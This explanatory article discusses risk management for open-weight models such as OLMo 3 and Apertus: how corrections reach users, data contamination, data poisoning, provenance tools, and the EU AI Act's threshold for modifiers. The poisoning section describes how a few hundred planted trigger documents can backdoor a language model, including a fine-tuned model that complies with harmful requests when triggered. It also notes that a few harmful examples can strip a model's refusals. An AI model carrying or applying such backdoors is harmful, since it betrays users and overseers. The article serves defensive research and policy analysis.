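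Both projects depend on a few funders. The US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia awarded Ai2 a combined $152 million in August 2025, according to Ai2's *NSF OMAI*. That is about 55 times the estimated cost of training OLMo 3, but it also has to fund a national infrastructure for open AI. Two Swiss public universities and the supercomputing centre develop Apertus, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues' project website lists the telecoms company Swisscom as a strategic partner. A hospital that plans to use either model for ten years is relying on these institutions to keep funding the project. If they stop, the hospital can keep its copy and hire someone else to maintain it, which customers of a closed model can't do when the provider retires it.

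### What an update can repair

Developers correct downloadable weights by releasing a new set. The Swiss AI Initiative promises a new set at least twice a year and advises users to replace their copies every six months. It doesn't supply a filter for the model's answers. People who want personal information or copyrighted text removed can write to the project or the dataset's owners, and the project then tries to update its data filters before the next release.

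Updating the filters may not be enough. The researchers built Apertus 1.5 by continuing to train the first version, so the new weights could still contain what the old ones learned from a document that has since been removed from the data. The Goldfish objective makes the model less likely to recite the text, but it doesn't prevent the model from learning facts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it, and that a fault in the data may require training again from scratch. For OLMo 3 32B, that would take about eight weeks.

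Users also have to install the correction. The web company Liip had a version of its Zurich chatbot running on Apertus 1.5 the day after EPFL and its partners released the model. Liip had to make that change itself, and an organisation less interested in new models might not bother. Liip also had to switch its main chatbot, which runs on a closed OpenAI model, to a newer model, but OpenAI can also make repairs without waiting for Liip.

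Anyone who downloads Apertus version 1.5 from the official page must share an email address and username. The project could in principle email them about a serious fault, if its privacy policy allows, but it couldn't reach people who got the weights from someone else.

Another problem is that corrections to a model don't automatically reach altered copies of it. *Apertus 1.5 8B* is a text-only conversion that runs in common software that doesn't yet support the original. If the Swiss team corrects its weights, people who use the conversion will keep the fault until its maker converts the corrected model or they switch to the original. A hospital's fine-tuned version would also keep the fault. The hospital can repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected release if it kept the training data, but it then has to test the result again.

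### Does public training data help people find faults?

Nobody can check a modern dataset by reading it. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 30,000 years to get through OLMo 3's pretraining data. Outsiders have to search the data for something they already suspect is there, as Waight and colleagues did when they looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX.

In some cases, reinforcement learning with false rewards has improved a model's scores as much as true rewards did. Ettinger and colleagues' OLMo 3 paper suggests that the developers' undisclosed midtraining data probably contained the test questions, so the training would have brought out answers the model had already seen. With a fully open model, researchers can search the data for test questions and remove any overlap before training. Ai2 did this for a set of models made for this kind of research.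 A safety test could mislead people in the same way if a model had already seen its questions.

Public training data can also help explain faults in a model's behaviour. Ettinger and colleagues say that researchers can trace OLMo 3's written reasoning back to its training data, and the Apertus project has produced separate studies on indexing its training data and on attributing a model's output to that data. If a medical assistant keeps recommending the wrong dose, such methods may help find the documents behind the error. With a closed model, only the developer can search the training data for the source.

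These examples support the view that openness permits useful checking, but each depended on a researcher who had a particular question and the skill to pursue it. They also concern slants, contaminated tests and ordinary errors, which are easier to find than a fault somebody has tried to hide.

### Poisoned documents

An attacker can hide a fault in a model by planting documents where a developer will collect them for training. The fault can be a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger, like the phrase that Qi and colleagues used with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ordinary tests will probably miss the backdoor.

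*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests the earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models got proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to train the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

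For every size of model, the attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the attack. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the training data when Souly and colleagues attacked fine-tuning. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse the rest. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

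The study doesn't show that somebody could do the same to a finished assistant by editing web pages. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic post-training, and earlier research on this is inconclusive. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a more complex one might need more poisoned documents. OLMo 3 32B was trained on about 21 times as many tokens as their largest model, so the finding may not hold at that scale, though nothing in the results suggests that a larger dataset protects a model.

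Public data probably make poisoning a little easier. An attacker can see which sites a project uses, run the published filters on a planted document to check that it gets through, and look up whether it was included after the next release. But attackers don't need this help to poison a closed model, because closed developers collect text from the public web too. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to affect 0.27 per cent of Dolma, an earlier version of the dataset behind OLMo. The same share of the data in their largest experiment would be about 700 million tokens, more than 1,600 times what the attack needed. With that much margin, an attacker wouldn't need to check whether each planted document got through.

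The benefit to defenders looks larger, at least once somebody suspects a problem. Souly and colleagues point out that defenders can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to the poisoned documents. Anyone can do this with a fully open model. A user who notices that a strange phrase makes the model misbehave can search the data for the phrase, find the documents and look for others from the same source. Without such a clue, the search is much harder. A filter might catch pages of random tokens, but poisoned documents that read like ordinary text would be hard to spot. Souly and colleagues also cite a method that teaches a model to give a particular response to a prompt without including that response in the training data, so even a perfect search for the response would find nothing.

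Apertus's additional pretraining data include synthetic documents made for research on poisoning and memorisation, and the project has published them. Researchers can use them to test whether a method for detecting poison finds documents they know are there. Openness also helped Souly and colleagues, who ran some of their experiments on Pythia, an older model whose published code and intermediate versions let them resume its training halfway through.

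### Tools that are still missing

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Several concern what happens after release, when users may not know which model they have. A copy on a hosting site can contain changes by several people, any of which could have added a backdoor.

One possible remedy is a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a model. If the mark depends on how the model generates text, anyone with the weights can turn it off. Researchers have therefore put marks into the weights, but a mark strong enough to survive tampering is hard to hide. Other methods compare the weights of two models to work out whether they share an ancestor, and can reconstruct a family tree for a set of models. These methods could help a project find altered copies of a faulty version, if those copies have been published.

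A third approach would use cryptographic records, which could let developers prove that they trained a model as they said they did without revealing private data. If this worked for large models, a closed developer could prove that it had filtered its data without publishing the data, which would reduce the advantage that fully open projects have now.

Hosting sites also lack a cheap way to test the thousands of models people upload. Testing each one after tampering would cost even more, because the tester has to fine-tune it first. Casper and colleagues suggest combining such tests with the family-tree methods. A site might, for instance, test one model thoroughly and then prioritize its close relatives.

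They also recommend releasing a model in stages. A developer can first give a small group access and watch for unexpected problems while it can still change the weights for everyone. This may be the most useful recommendation for an open project, since its simplest form needs no new technology. More elaborate versions would keep part of the model on the developer's computers, or encrypt it, but current encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, about a thousandth the size of Apertus 70B.

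### When a modifier becomes responsible under EU law

If an altered model causes harm, it matters who had a duty to test and document it. The EU's AI Act puts such duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, and in July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on when somebody who modifies a model also becomes a provider. According to the law firm Freshfields, this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes that it does if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Its *General FAQ* still gave this figure in April 2026 and said that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

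A rough calculation shows how high the threshold is. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token:

computing ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

For the pretraining of OLMo 3 32B, this gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 3.5 × 10²³. If a hospital fine-tunes the model on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each and goes through them three times, it trains on 15 million tokens and uses about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. It would have to do roughly 122,000 times as much training to reach the threshold.

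Because the number of weights is the same before and after, the token counts are enough to estimate the share. The table gives these estimates for some of the much heavier training described earlier. The original developers made the Apertus updates, but the updates show how much training an outsider could do without exceeding the threshold.

| Further training | Tokens added | Share of original training (%) |
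|---|---|---|
| The hospital's fine-tuning of OLMo 3 32B | 15 million | 0.0003 |
| O'Brien and colleagues' attempt to restore filtered biology | 305 million | 0.06 |
| Tice and colleagues' extra stage of bad examples | 1 billion | 0.2 |
| Update to Apertus 70B | 2 trillion | 13 |
| Update to Apertus 8B | 4 trillion | 27 |
| **Threshold** | | **33** |

The threshold is therefore a poor measure of danger. Training on ten harmful examples can remove a model's refusals, and the person who does this stays far below the threshold. The rule may be a sensible way to spare small companies paperwork, but it won't identify the people who make models less safe.

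Somebody who crosses the threshold need only document the modification, summarise the data they added and have a copyright policy for it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If the original counts as a model with systemic risk, however, they must meet all the duties for such models and notify the Commission. When the original developer trains the model further, that training always counts as part of the same model's life, however much computing it uses, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Swiss team therefore stays responsible for Apertus 1.5 as a continuation of the first version.

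Oddly, the threshold in the guidelines also depends on whether the modifier knows or can estimate how much computing went into the original model. If not, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. For an ordinary model of OLMo 3's size, the first figure would be about a tenth of the threshold calculated above. Someone who adapts OLMo 3 can look up its training record and use the higher limit, while someone who adapts a similar model with no such record may become a provider after much less training.
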